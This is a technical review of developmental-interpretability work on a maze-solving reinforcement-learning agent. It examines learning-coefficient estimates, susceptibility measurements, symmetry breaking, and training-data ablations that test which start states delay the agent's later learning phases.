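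Studies of supervised learning use a much lower nβ, such as the 30 used in both *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). That would be too low for the mouse. Its best possible return is about 0.86, so no disturbance can raise its regret by more than that, and at nβ = 30 the estimate could never exceed 26. A language model's loss has no such upper limit.

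A localization of 200 lets the sampler move far from the checkpoint. A weight with no effect on regret would have a standard deviation of √(1/200), or 0.07. Over nearly 200,000 weights, this would add up to a distance of about 31 from the checkpoint, whose weights have a norm of 70 to 77. Plain SGLD would cover about 26 of that distance in 6,000 steps, but preconditioning changes the figure.

### Three ways for the sampler to fail

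Elliott and colleagues describe three failures and the settings that lead to each:

| Failure | Regret of the copies | Settings that cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler trains the mouse | Often lower than the checkpoint's, so the estimate can be negative | Low localization, high nβ, small steps |
| The sampler wanders off to generic bad policies | High, and similar for every checkpoint | Low localization, low nβ, large steps |
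| The sampler hardly moves | So close to the checkpoint's that noise hides the difference | High localization, low nβ |

The remedy for each failure is to change the settings in the opposite direction, but going too far causes another failure. For example, raising nβ keeps the sampler away from bad policies but also makes it more likely to train the mouse. That risk is greatest in phases 1 and 2, because there is still a better policy to find.

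Advice about step size also differs. Chen and colleagues saw the first failure in their small autoencoder, where a badly chosen step size let a chain drop into a solution with lower loss. They fixed it with smaller steps and longer chains, but Elliott and colleagues list small steps among its causes. Plotting the regret along every chain is therefore safer than following a rule about step size. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes a similar routine for supervised learning: sweeping over the settings, picking a promising combination, then inspecting the loss along its chains to choose the burn-in and chain length.

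Repeating the estimate with nβ at 500 and 2,000 would be another good check. Where the theory applies, doubling nβ halves the average rise in regret and leaves the estimate unchanged. If the estimate doubles instead, something other than regret is limiting the sampler's movement.

### Known errors of SGLD

Even a chain with no visible problems can give a biased estimate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the estimator loses its theoretical guarantee of being unbiased when it uses SGLD. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, however, SGLD's results agreed with those of a slower method that corrects errors by accepting or rejecting each step.

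A harder test uses networks whose true LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived exact values. It compared five samplers at two kinds of optimal solution. Special solutions have the lowest possible LLC, and generic solutions are less degenerate. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at special solutions but was accurate at generic ones. Preconditioned SGLD overestimated it at generic solutions, though its estimates varied less.

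Preconditioning nevertheless worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks in the correct order. The claim about the mouse is mainly about order, since it says that later phases have higher LLCs. If later phases are also less degenerate in the sense of this benchmark, the bias would exaggerate the differences between phases without creating them. But deep linear networks are only one kind of degenerate model, and Hitchcock and Hoogland stress that no existing theory explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The usual proofs of convergence assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and deep linear networks don't satisfy that assumption.

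They also found that preconditioned SGLD fails visibly when the steps are too large, because its estimates rise far above half the number of weights, the theoretical maximum for an LLC. That maximum is 98,722 for the mouse, but the mouse's limited return caps the estimate at about 860, so the same failure could produce a plausible number.

### The LLC in each phase

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, at six checkpoints in each phase. Dividing their average estimates by nβ gives the average rise in regret during sampling. The largest possible rise is the return of an ideal policy in that phase, because a mouse's return cannot fall below zero.

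| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation | Average rise in regret | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The estimate rises quickly at each transition while regret falls, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They predicted this result, and it could have turned out otherwise. However, estimates vary widely within phases 2 and 3, so a single estimate is a poor guide to which phase an agent is in. For example, an estimate of 170 would be unremarkable in phase 2, as would 245 in phase 3.

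The size of the rise in phase 3 is a reason not to take the numbers literally. The LLC is defined by what happens when regret rises very slightly, but here the copies' regret rises by 0.33 on average. That is nearly the 0.37 that separates phase 2 from phase 3, so a disturbed phase 3 mouse does only slightly better on average than an intact phase 2 mouse. In one run, Elliott and colleagues report an estimate of 475 at the start of phase 3, which means the copies did worse than a phase 2 mouse. The estimates therefore describe the regret landscape over a fairly large region around the checkpoint.

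At this scale, the estimate depends on how steeply regret rises as well as on how many directions matter. If regret rises as c × w² in some direction, the pull towards the checkpoint reduces that direction's contribution from 1/2 to

1/2 × nβc / (nβc + 100).

At nβ = 1,000, the contribution is 0.45 for c = 1 and 0.25 for c = 0.1. Making every reward ten times larger would therefore raise the estimate but leave the true LLC unchanged.

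The theory would correctly predict which settings make agents skip phase 2 if the true LLC of phase 3 were about 400, which is higher than the estimate. The pull towards the checkpoint and the cap on regret could both make the estimate too low. But the known bias of preconditioned SGLD probably makes it too high, which weakens the case that a low estimate explains the theory's errors in timing. Nobody has measured whether the upward or downward bias is larger.

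### Checks against simpler explanations

Changes in the size of the weights probably do not explain the jumps in the LLC estimates. Elliott and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights grows steadily through training, with no steps at the transitions. This growth should also lower the estimates gradually, because a disturbance of a given size matters less to a network with larger weights, but the estimates jump upwards.

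The LLC is not a linear function of regret. If it were, it would rise by the same amount per unit of regret removed at both transitions. In the 23-run comparison by Elliott and colleagues, the amounts differed (t = 4.74, p = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵). The two rates are roughly 700 and 550, estimated from the average LLCs and the regrets of ideal policies.

The test rules out a linear relationship between the LLC and regret, but a curve could still fit all three phases. Estimates based only on levels with the cheese in the corner are more informative, because phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret there. If the LLC depended only on regret, these estimates would not show the second transition. In many runs they spike or change slope suddenly at that point, so the way the network processes corner levels changes even though its behaviour on them does not.

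These estimates also have a firmer theoretical basis in phase 2, because phase 2 probably isn't a local minimum of regret on the full mixture of levels. However, they are much noisier, both within and between runs. Elliott and colleagues suspect that better settings would reduce the noise, but they have not tried any. The corner estimates are good evidence that the LLC reflects more than regret, but they don't reliably show how much the LLC changes.

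### Which layers carry the complexity

A researcher can locate complexity within the network by letting the sampler change only one part's weights and keeping the rest fixed at their checkpoint values. This gives the weight-restricted LLC. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applied it to the attention heads of language models, and Elliott and colleagues estimated it for the six parts of the mouse's network.

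In phase 1, the last two layers have by far the highest values. One of them is the policy layer, which holds only 1,028 of the 197,444 weights, so the ranking does not simply follow size. When the agent enters phase 2, the values of the three convolutional blocks rise sharply and overtake those of the other parts. The values of all six parts peak as the agent enters phase 3, and those of the convolutional blocks remain the highest.

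This result matches the answer known in advance. A phase 1 mouse ignores the grid and favours two of the four moves, which requires only its last layers. A phase 2 mouse also needs the convolutional blocks, because it has to detect walls and cheese. Tracking only the agent's overall performance could not have revealed this difference between layers.

The LLCs of the parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. Suppose two layers have one weight each and the regret is (w₁w₂ − 1)². With w₂ frozen at 1, the regret is (w₁ − 1)², so the first layer has an LLC of 1/2, and by symmetry so does the second. But the whole network also has an LLC of 1/2, because a larger w₁ can make up for a smaller w₂. The layer values are therefore better for comparing layers, or following one layer over time, than for dividing the total into shares.

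### Would rare rewards also make the LLC rise?

Plateaus are consistent with both the trade-off theory and the account based on rare rewards, so they can't be used to choose between the two explanations of the stages. We would also expect the LLC to rise under either explanation, although only the trade-off theory predicted this in advance.

A phase 2 mouse gets no reward in 42.5% of its episodes. Perturbing its weights cannot lower its reward in those episodes, so they add nothing to the rise in regret during sampling. The regret landscape is nearly flat there, which is also why REINFORCE learns almost nothing from them. Once the mouse learns to reach the cheese in those episodes, perturbations can lower its reward, and the LLC estimate rises. This happens regardless of what kept the mouse in phase 2 for so long.

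The higher return of the later policies explains only part of the rise in the LLC. If sampling reduced the mouse's return by the same share in every phase, an LLC of 28 in phase 1 would grow to 40 in phase 2 and 70 in phase 3, but the estimates are 126 and 329. Sampling therefore removes a larger share of the return in the later phases, probably because the later policies depend on more of what is on the grid, which fits the results for single layers. Both the higher return and the greater sensitivity to sampling are properties of the policies themselves, so any learner that went through these three policies in this order should show a rising LLC, including one slowed only by rare rewards.

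The measurements therefore support a premise of the trade-off theory, that the later policies are more complex, but they don't show that complexity causes the delay. The fall in LLC during phase 3 is harder to explain with rare rewards, because the mouse already reaches the cheese everywhere. The fall suggests that training favours simpler weights among equally good ones, but it doesn't explain the timing of the earlier transitions.

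The 23 existing runs with all three phases could provide a first test of the cause. The trade-off theory predicts that phase 2 lasts longer in runs where the LLC rises more during that phase. The rare-reward account predicts that it lasts longer in runs where the mouse seldom moves right or down at the start of the phase. Noise in the LLC estimates could hide the first relationship, so failing to find it would be only weak evidence against the trade-off theory.

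A stronger test would be to add random moves during training, because they change neither the regret nor the LLC of a given policy. If rare rewards cause the wait, the random moves should shorten phase 2. If phase 2 became much shorter while the LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 stayed near 126 and 329, complexity could not be the main reason for the wait.

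## Measuring which start states shape which parts of the network

The weight-restricted LLC shows that the convolutional blocks account for much of the network's complexity in phase 2, but not which start states they matter for. They might matter equally for every start state, or mainly for those where the mouse is below the cheese. Susceptibilities can distinguish these cases because they give one number for each pair of a start state and a part of the network.

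The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in response to a weak magnetic field, which gives clues to the material's inner structure. In Baker and colleagues' work on a language model with 3 million parameters, a slight shift in the training text replaces the field, and the average loss while only one attention head varies replaces the magnetisation. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier words. They then looked for patterns in how the 16 heads responded to individual word fragments. The strongest pattern explained over 95% of the variation and was nearly the same for all heads. The second explained less than 2%, but in all four training runs it separated the heads that work together to continue repeated sequences from the rest. Researchers had already identified those heads by other means, so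 the result could be checked against a known answer.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the same measurements through training. Fragments that continue a repeated sequence moved away from the others as the mechanism for continuing such sequences formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off, which revealed a previously unnoticed structure.

### Making one start state slightly more common

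The mouse has no training text, so Elliott and colleagues change how often it begins in a particular start state s. With a small probability h the episode begins in s, and otherwise the program draws the start as usual. If G is the ordinary regret and G_s is the regret when every episode begins in s, the new regret is

G_h = (1 − h) G + h G_s.

The observed quantity is the increase in regret over its value at the checkpoint, G(w) − G(w*), while only one part C of the network varies. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of this quantity changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. Elliott and colleagues also derive versions for changes to the reward or the rules of the environment, but their experiments change only the start states.

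It might seem that measuring this rate requires new samples for every start state. It doesn't, because changing h only reweights the samples that are already there. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies the method to reward models, explains the mechanism this way. Each sample's probability gets multiplied by

exp(−nβh (G_s − G)),

and the total is then rescaled to 1. Samples that do badly from s lose probability. If those samples also have a high observed quantity, its average falls, and if the two are unrelated, the average stays the same. For small h, the rate of change is exactly a covariance:

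χ_C(s) = Cov(G − G*, G − G_s),

where G* is the checkpoint's regret. One set of samples from the unperturbed posterior therefore serves all 14,520 start states.

Sampling from the posterior, rather than just adding random noise to the weights, seems to matter. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compared the two in a language model with 14 million parameters. With plain Gaussian noise, the strongest pattern explained 87% of the variation, compared with 71% for posterior sampling, and a clustering algorithm found 288 groups of fragments, compared with 510. Plain noise clearly gives more uniform results, though more groups are not necessarily more accurate.

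### The estimator

Elliott and colleagues use the same six parts of the network as for the weight-restricted LLC. For one part at one checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run SGLD chains in which only part C varies, with the same settings as for the LLC.
2. Run other chains in which all the weights vary.
3. At every recorded sample, solve the equations for the exact return from each start state. This gives G and every G_s.
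4. Combine the averages:

χ̂_C(s) = avg_C[(G − G*)(G − G_s)] − avg_C[G − G*] × avg_full[G − G_s].

Here avg_C is the average over the chains from step 1, and avg_full is the average over those from step 2. Doing this for all six parts gives 87,120 numbers per checkpoint. It takes 35 chains (five for each part and five for the full network) at about half a GPU-hour each, or 17 GPU-hours. Elliott and colleagues therefore sampled only the second feedforward layer for most comparisons across many runs.

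G is the average of G_s over all start states, weighted by how often each occurs, so the susceptibilities for each part of the network must average to zero under the same weights. This provides a simple check on an implementation of the estimator.

Because the last term comes from different chains, the estimator is not an ordinary covariance. Rearranging it gives two pieces:

χ̂_C(s) = Cov_C(G − G*, G − G_s) + avg_C[G − G*] × (avg_full[G_s − G] − avg_C[G_s − G]).

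The first piece is the covariance within the chains that vary only part C. The second depends on how much worse start s does than the average start when the sampler disturbs the whole network, compared with when it disturbs only part C. Baker and colleagues use the same construction, which follows from their formal definition. That definition confines the observed quantity to one part but compares it with the posterior over all the weights.

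The second piece can easily be larger, because it depends on the average rise in regret, while the covariance depends on the standard deviation. By the volume law behind the LLC, a part with an LLC of 100 has an average rise in regret of 0.1 at nβ = 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

### An example with two weights

Elliott and colleagues interpret a susceptibility as the rate at which the complexity of a part of the network changes as start state s becomes more common. A positive value would then mean that more episodes from s make the part more complex, and a negative value that they make it simpler. A small example that is in neither paper shows that this interpretation can fail.

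Suppose there are two equally likely classes of start, with regrets w₁² and w₂². The total regret is then (w₁² + w₂²)/2, and its minimum is at zero. Under the posterior with a flat prior, w₁ and w₂ are independent, each with variance 1/(nβ), so w₁² has variance 2/(nβ)². If the observed part is w₁, the observed quantity is w₁²/2. For the first class, G − G_s = (w₂² − w₁²)/2, and the covariance is

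−1/4 × 2/(nβ)² = −1/(2(nβ)²).

For the second class the sign is reversed, which gives +1/(2(nβ)²).

The LLC of w₁ does not change in either case. Making the first class more common changes the regret along w₁ from w₁²/2 to (1 + h)w₁²/2, which is steeper but still quadratic, so the LLC remains 1/2. Elliott and colleagues note that the true LLC cannot change gradually, so they refer to an "effective" LLC at finite nβ. In this example the effective LLC is also 1/2 for every h.

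The discrepancy comes from what the covariance holds fixed. When the first class becomes more common, the sampler strays less far along w₁, so the average of w₁²/2 falls. But the regret caused by straying a given distance has risen, and the two effects cancel. A rate of change of complexity has to include both, and the covariance includes only the first. These are the values multiplied by (nβ)²:

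| | First class more common | Second class more common |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correction for the changed regret | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in effective complexity | 0 | 0 |
| Estimator with two kinds of chain | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Elliott and colleagues include the correction in their mathematics but describe it as lower order in nβ. Here the correction and the covariance are both proportional to 1/(nβ)², so they have the same order. The same scaling is likely near any minimum that all the starts share, since sampled regrets there shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ). Baker and colleagues derive the link to the LLC using an observed quantity that changes with the data, so their derivation includes the correction, but their estimator omits it.

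The mouse's sampler includes a pull towards the checkpoint. With that pull, the estimated LLC of w₁ would rise slightly when the first class became more common, even though the covariance would still be negative. The sign of the covariance therefore does not reliably indicate whether a part becomes simpler.

Baker and colleagues' other reading of the sign is more accurate. A negative covariance means that disturbing the part in ways that raise the overall regret tends to raise the regret from start s even more. In the example, the first class has the negative value and depends entirely on w₁, while the second does not depend on w₁. But this reading applies only to the covariance, and the second piece of the estimator can have the opposite sign.

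### Where starts without reward appear

Starts that never earn any reward offer a way to check the published plots. In phase 2, a mouse that starts to the left of the cheese gets no reward, and small disturbances of its weights barely change that, so its regret is practically constant. All starts with constant regret should have the same susceptibility. That value is generally not zero, because the formula compares G_s with G, and G still varies.

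If λ_C is the LLC of the part and λ that of the whole network, the volume law gives

λ_C / (nβ)² for the covariance alone,

λ_C (λ_C + 1 − λ) / (nβ)² for the published estimator.

The first is always positive, and the second is negative whenever the whole network's LLC exceeds the part's by more than 1. For a part with an LLC of 40 in phase 2, where the whole network's LLC averages 126, the values would be 0.00004 and −0.0034. The second value is about as large in magnitude as the typical spread of the susceptibilities in that phase.

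Elliott and colleagues describe these starts as concentrated "near the origin", but their phase 1 measurements show that this is only approximately true. Excluding 20 unusual start states, the starts outside the rewarded directions are on average 0.00036 from the origin. This is about the same as the overall spread of 0.00035, although the two figures are computed slightly differently. The estimator's formula gives a distance of 0.00025 for two parts with an LLC of 10 each, so the measured distance is plausible.

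The sign is harder to reconcile with a plain covariance. Since the weighted average is zero, the rewarded and unrewarded starts must on average lie on opposite sides of zero. The covariance would put the rewarded starts on the negative side, but the second piece can move them to the positive side. In the plots for phase 2, the marks on the convolutional axis run from zero to a positive number in eight of ten runs, so the rewarded starts seem to lie mostly on the positive side. Either the second piece outweighs the covariance, or the plots use a different sign or centring from the formula. Printing the weighted average for each plot would help settle which explanation is right.

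The choice of zero doesn't affect how start states group together. Adding a constant to all the susceptibilities of one part of the network moves every point by the same amount, so the distances between points stay the same. For this reason, Baker and colleagues subtract the average before looking for patterns. Results about which start states belong together are therefore more reliable than results about whether a susceptibility is positive or negative.

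### Phases 1 and 2

To compare start states, Elliott and colleagues sort them into eight directions, named after where the mouse is relative to the cheese. In a "Right" start, the mouse is directly to the right of the cheese and has to move left. Each straight direction contains 605 start states, and each diagonal one contains 3,025.

They measured all six parts in ten runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The overall spread of the susceptibilities changes greatly during training:

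| Checkpoint | Spread of susceptibilities | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0.00035 | 0.00017 |
| Phase 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 |
| Start of phase 3 | 0.0119 | 0.0028 |
| End of phase 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0014 |

In phase 1, the convolutional blocks account for 1.2% of the variation, and the strongest pattern across start states depends mainly on the second feedforward layer or the policy layer in all ten runs. In phase 2, the strongest pattern depends mainly on the convolutional blocks and explains 87% to 97% of the variation. Both results agree with the weight-restricted LLCs and with what the mouse needs in each phase.

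Right, Down-Right and Down stand out from the other directions in both phases. Together they contain the 4,235 start states from which a phase 2 mouse reaches the cheese. Elliott and colleagues see their separation in phase 1 as a sign that the network already has some latent "understanding" of the environment's geometry, before its policy uses it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a policy that always moves up or left earns reward from some starts and none from others, whatever its network represents. Even a network with no access to the grid would produce different values of G_s for the two groups of starts.

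The unusual start states in phase 1 form two thin lines in the plots. Elliott and colleagues call these lines streaks. In one streak, the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse is in the left column; in the other, the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is in the top row. Phase 1 mice normally earn no reward from these starts, yet the susceptibilities for these starts lie about four times as far from the origin as those for other unrewarded starts.

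The mouse's behaviour suggests a reason. A phase 1 mouse in the left column climbs to the corner and spends the rest of the episode bumping into the walls, one step to the left of the cheese. Even if it stepped right only once in 1,000 moves, it would have about a 10% chance of doing so in 100 moves. A small change in the weights can therefore noticeably change the return from these starts, but not from starts where the cheese is far away on the wrong side. This would also make these starts a likely place for the mouse to learn that moving right can earn the reward. Elliott and colleagues tested their role by removing them from training.

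### A second cloud in phase 3

During the transition to phase 3, the other five directions begin to move away from the origin. By the first checkpoint of phase 3, they form a second cloud with large positive susceptibilities. Right, Down-Right and Down stay closer to the origin and partly below it. The strongest pattern is still mainly in the convolutional blocks.

This result is more interesting than those from the earlier phases because the measurement still separates the two groups of starts, even though the mouse now reaches the cheese from all of them. Elliott and colleagues propose that the network contains something like two subroutines, one that is still relatively simple and handles the starts a phase 2 mouse already solved, and a new, more complex one that handles the rest. They claim only that some weights may matter much more for one group of starts than for the other, not that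 the network has a clean branch.

The low susceptibilities of the old group fit this idea, but the example with two weights weakens them as evidence for it. Elliott and colleagues infer that the old starts use a simpler subroutine because making them more common would simplify the network, but a low susceptibility does not establish that. If the second piece of the estimator dominates, the plot shows only that the newly learned starts lose more return when the sampler disturbs the whole network. One would expect this of a skill the network has just acquired, whether or not it uses separate machinery.

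The training mixture could also explain this result. At α = 0.6, 57.5% of episodes begin in the old group. The sampler uses the same mixture, so it penalises worse performance from those starts more heavily. If the two groups used separate but equally sensitive weights, average regret during sampling would be 35% higher for the rarer group, and the second piece of the estimator would tend to give that group a higher susceptibility as a result.

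Sampling with uniformly placed cheese removes this imbalance. When Elliott and colleagues sampled this way for agents trained with α below 1, the grouping did not appear consistently, even late in phase 3. This does not prove that the sampler causes the grouping, since the weights also depend on the training mixture. But a robust division inside the network should not depend so strongly on how the sampler places the cheese.

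Elliott and colleagues also looked for traces of phase 2 in 104 agents trained with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. They compared the average susceptibility of Down-Right with that of the other three diagonal directions. At the end of training, Down-Right's susceptibility relative to the others was lower in agents that had visited phase 2 than in agents that had skipped it (p = 0.00016). But the agents that visited phase 2 had also entered phase 3 later, which left less time for the difference to fade. The two groups did not differ significantly when each agent was measured 6,000 updates after it entered phase 3 (p = 0.15). At that point, Down-Right's relative susceptibility still correlated weakly with the time spent in phase 2 (−0.22, compared with −0.37 at the end of training).

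So there is little sign of a lasting subroutine inherited from phase 2. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training may quickly erase a real division, or that the grouping may be a passing feature of a network that has just gone through a transition. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Over the rest of phase 3, the two clouds move closer together and the overall spread shrinks, on average by a factor of 7.1 within a run. Much of this probably reflects the falling LLC. Each piece of the estimator multiplies one regret by another, so if the regrets from sampling fall to some fraction of their former size, susceptibilities should fall to roughly the square of that fraction. In a set of 30 runs at α = 0.6, the median LLC at the end of phase 3 was 36% of its value at the start. Squaring that gives 13%, a drop by a factor of almost eight. The distance between the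 clouds relative to the spread within them is a better test of merging, because it does not depend on the overall scale. This relative distance also falls, but much less regularly. Its average rank correlation with the update number is −0.52, compared with −0.96 for the plain distance.

### When the training favours no direction

Even with α = 1, one or two of the straight directions usually form a separate group with low susceptibilities after 2,000 updates.

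Elliott and colleagues detect these distinguished directions from the susceptibilities for the second feedforward layer. They pool the values for the four diagonal directions and count a straight direction as distinguished if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities is below the 1st percentile of the pooled values, so the two groups can hardly overlap. The rule uses only the order of the values, so it does not depend on their scale or zero point. The groups are usually visible in every layer, least reliably in the first and last.

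By this rule, 80 of 101 runs (79.2%) had one or two distinguished directions:

| Distinguished | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Right only | 12.9% |
| Down only | 8.9% |
| Left only | 17.8% |
| Up only | 17.8% |
| Two adjacent directions | 20.8% |
| Two opposite directions | 1.0% |
| None, or three or more | 20.8% |

When two directions stand out, they are almost always adjacent, such as Left and Up (21 of 22 cases). If every pair were equally likely, a third of the cases would be opposite pairs, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 600 tries. Perhaps the network tends to single out at most one direction along each axis, for instance by treating one as a default and the other as an exception. Elliott and colleagues report the frequencies but do not discuss this pattern.

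For agents trained with α below 1, the distinguished group often includes diagonal directions, so the strict rule rarely finds it. Elliott and colleagues instead rank all eight directions by median susceptibility and look for the largest low group whose 95th percentile lies below the 5th percentile of the remaining directions. At the start of phase 3, this looser rule finds distinguished straight directions in 66 of 104 runs at α = 0.5 but only 29 of 67 at α = 0.6. The two clouds are therefore less common than the example plots suggest. Rules based on differences between averages, or on the largest gap between medians, find groups in more runs.

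### Symmetry breaking

When α = 1, rotating the grid by a quarter turn or reflecting it does not change the task. The start states remain equally likely, and an optimal policy remains optimal once its moves are rotated or reflected too. A particular network does not have to share this symmetry, and each run settles on its own distinguished directions. Elliott and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term physicists use for cases like a pencil balanced on its tip, which has to fall in some direction even though it has no preferred one.

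The symmetry is not perfect, because the network processes the sides of the grid slightly differently. Its last pooling step reduces four cells to two, using windows three cells wide that move two cells at a time. Two windows cover five cells, so they cannot fit symmetrically over four. This might explain why Left and Up were each distinguished in 29.7% of runs, compared with 21.8% for Right and 19.8% for Down, although the difference could also be due to chance.

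The random weights at the start of training seem to decide most of the outcome. Elliott and colleagues took two networks, one that had developed a strong Right group and one with a strong Left group. They trained each again from its original starting weights, changing only the random choices of episodes and moves. Every new run developed the same distinguished direction as the original. The whole pattern of susceptibilities was also nearly identical among runs with the same starting weights, with an average distance of 0.024 on a scale where 0 means the same pattern, compared with 0.971 between runs with different starting weights. (The text gives the number of runs per set of starting weights as ten in one sentence and five in another, and the figure shows ten.)

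*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities come from sampling around a checkpoint, so the method has no independent training runs to show whether a response is reproducible. For the mouse, though, these reruns from the same starting weights do reproduce the measured pattern, at least up to update 2,000.

The evidence comes from only two sets of starting weights, both chosen because they led to a strong group. Networks with weaker groups might depend more on chance during training. Elliott and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold in other environments. The mouse's task has few states, and each update averages over roughly 600,000 steps, so different runs train on almost the same data. The internal structure of an agent that learns from smaller batches in a larger world could depend more on what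 happens during training.

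## Testing the measurements by changing the training data

A susceptibility comes from sampling around a single checkpoint, so it cannot show by itself that a start state affected the course of training. Changing the training data is a more direct test. If a method identifies certain start states as important for a later transition, a researcher can remove them, train new agents and see whether the transition still happens at the same point in training.

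The test needs a control, because removing any data can affect training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) tests a method that estimates which records of an agent's experience harm its learning, then drops them. Agents trained this way matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. When the researchers dropped a similar share of records at random, agents did significantly worse than with ordinary training.

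### Removing the streaks

Elliott and colleagues tested the effect of removing the two streaks from the training data, the 20 start states whose phase 1 susceptibilities stand out from those of other unrewarded starts. In these starts, the cheese lies next to the top-left corner along one wall, and the mouse is somewhere along the other. The researchers reasoned that unrewarded directions influence the weights in phase 1 mainly through these starts. If the network treats each direction as a unit, removing these starts should make phase 3 harder to reach.

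They trained 100 agents at α = 0.6 without the streaks. As a control, they trained another 100 without the mirror-image starts, in which the cheese is next to the bottom-right corner and the mouse is on the bottom row or against the right-hand wall. The control therefore removes the same number of starts, from the same two directions, Up-Right and Down-Left. The table gives the share of runs that had reached phase 3, with 95% intervals:

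| Training data | Runs | By update 5,000 | By update 16,270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start states | 105 | 35.2% (26.7–44.8) | 91.4% (85.7–96.2) |
| Mirrored starts removed | 100 | 37.0% (28.0–47.0) | 89.0% (83.0–95.0) |
| Streaks removed | 100 | 18.0% (11.0–26.0) | 67.0% (58.0–76.0) |

The control removal made no significant difference, but removing the streaks clearly did. If the two removals were equally harmful, a final gap as large as 67% versus 89% would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

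The effect is surprisingly large given that the 20 starts make up only 0.08% of training episodes, or about eight of the 9,600 in each update.

Removing the streaks seems to delay phase 3 rather than prevent it. We can estimate the rate at which waiting runs enter phase 3 from the logarithm of the share still waiting. Without the streaks, this rate is 46% of the baseline rate up to update 5,000 and 45% afterwards. If it stayed constant, these agents would need about twice as much training to catch up with the baseline.

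The experiment measures the time from the start of training to phase 3, not the length of phase 2 alone. But phase 2 normally begins near update 990, so even doubling the length of phase 1 would explain little of the gap.

### Was the method needed to pick these states?

The streaks may matter because an early agent is most likely to find the cheese there by luck. Elliott and colleagues do not discuss this simpler explanation for the result.

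From these starts, a phase 1 mouse gets stuck in the corner, one step from the cheese. It reaches the corner in about 20 moves even from the far end of the wall, so with a limit of 64 steps it has at least 40 left. If it steps towards the cheese 1% of the time, its chance of reaching it within 40 steps is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. For the average start from which a phase 2 mouse fails, the chance is closer to one in ten billion. If the explanation based on rare rewards is right, the streaks are an unusually good place to learn that moving right or down can lead to reward.

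An early agent has no such opportunity from the mirrored starts, because it moves up and left, away from the cheese. The control shows that removing 20 starts from these directions does not always delay phase 3. But it cannot show whether the streaks matter because of their place in the network's internal structure or because they supply lucky rewards.

A rough count suggests that lucky rewards could explain much of the delay. Suppose a phase 2 mouse chooses up and left equally often where both are allowed, and occasionally steps right or down. The streaks would then supply between a quarter and a half of all rewards that depend on a single step right or down, even though they make up only 0.14% of uniform starts. The share depends on the time limit and on how rare these steps are.

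Start states can also affect learning without changing how a network represents its input. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-stage task in which an agent can take an immediate reward or continue towards a final one. Some agents started every episode at the first stage, while others temporarily started episodes across all four stages before going back to the first. The temporary change improved the return of agents with a very narrow encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, even when the researchers kept the encoder fixed.

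The streaks probably stand out because of these lucky rewards, so this isn't evidence that the susceptibilities were wrong. But a researcher could probably have found the same starts by computing the exact return from every start state at a phase 1 checkpoint and looking for the highest returns among the directions that normally earn nothing. That takes almost no computing time, whereas measuring all the susceptibilities at one checkpoint takes about 17 GPU-hours.

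Other methods estimate the influence of training data more directly. *RL-IF* (2026) defines the influence of a training sample as the change in a later outcome if training had continued without that sample. Its estimate includes the sample's effect on the experience the agent collects afterwards. This matters for the mouse because one lucky step makes the next one more likely. Susceptibilities at a checkpoint do not account for these successive effects during training.

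A better control would remove starts with unusual susceptibilities but little chance of a lucky reward. Elliott and colleagues often saw similar streaks for other positions of the cheese, and these may include suitable starts. If removing them also delayed phase 3, susceptibilities would provide information that the simpler calculation doesn't. If removing them had no effect, but removing starts with frequent lucky rewards and without unusual susceptibilities did delay phase 3, the simpler calculation would be the better predictor of which starts affect phase 3.

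Removing the streaks at different times could also help separate the explanations. In phase 1, the mouse often walks past the cheese and gets stuck in the corner beside it from other starts too, and the streaks account for only about a sixth of these cases. In phase 2, the mouse no longer walks past the cheese, and the streaks are 20 of the 22 starts that leave it stuck beside the cheese. If lucky rewards explain the result, removing the streaks only after update 1,000 should cause most of the delay. If the streaks matter because of their influence on the weights in phase 1, most of the delay should come from removing them only before update 1,000.

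A more general reason to vary the timing is that removing a start state for the whole run shows only its combined effect over all stages. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicts that the influence of one training example on another can peak sharply or change sign at a transition. Experiments with a toy model and language models support the idea that influence changes with the stage of learning.

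### Making one direction more common

The other intervention by Elliott and colleagues adds start states instead of removing them. With the cheese placed uniformly at random, most networks develop one or two distinguished directions, but the directions vary between runs. Elliott and colleagues tested whether they could influence the choice by drawing some episodes only from Right starts, in which the mouse is directly to the right of the cheese:

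Λ = η Λ_uniform + (1 − η) Λ_Right.

With η = 0.8, an extra 20% of episodes come from Right starts. Uniform placement already produces some of these starts, so their total share is slightly higher:

| η | Right starts as a share of episodes | Runs with Right as the only distinguished direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 4% | 13 of 101 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 60 of 100 |
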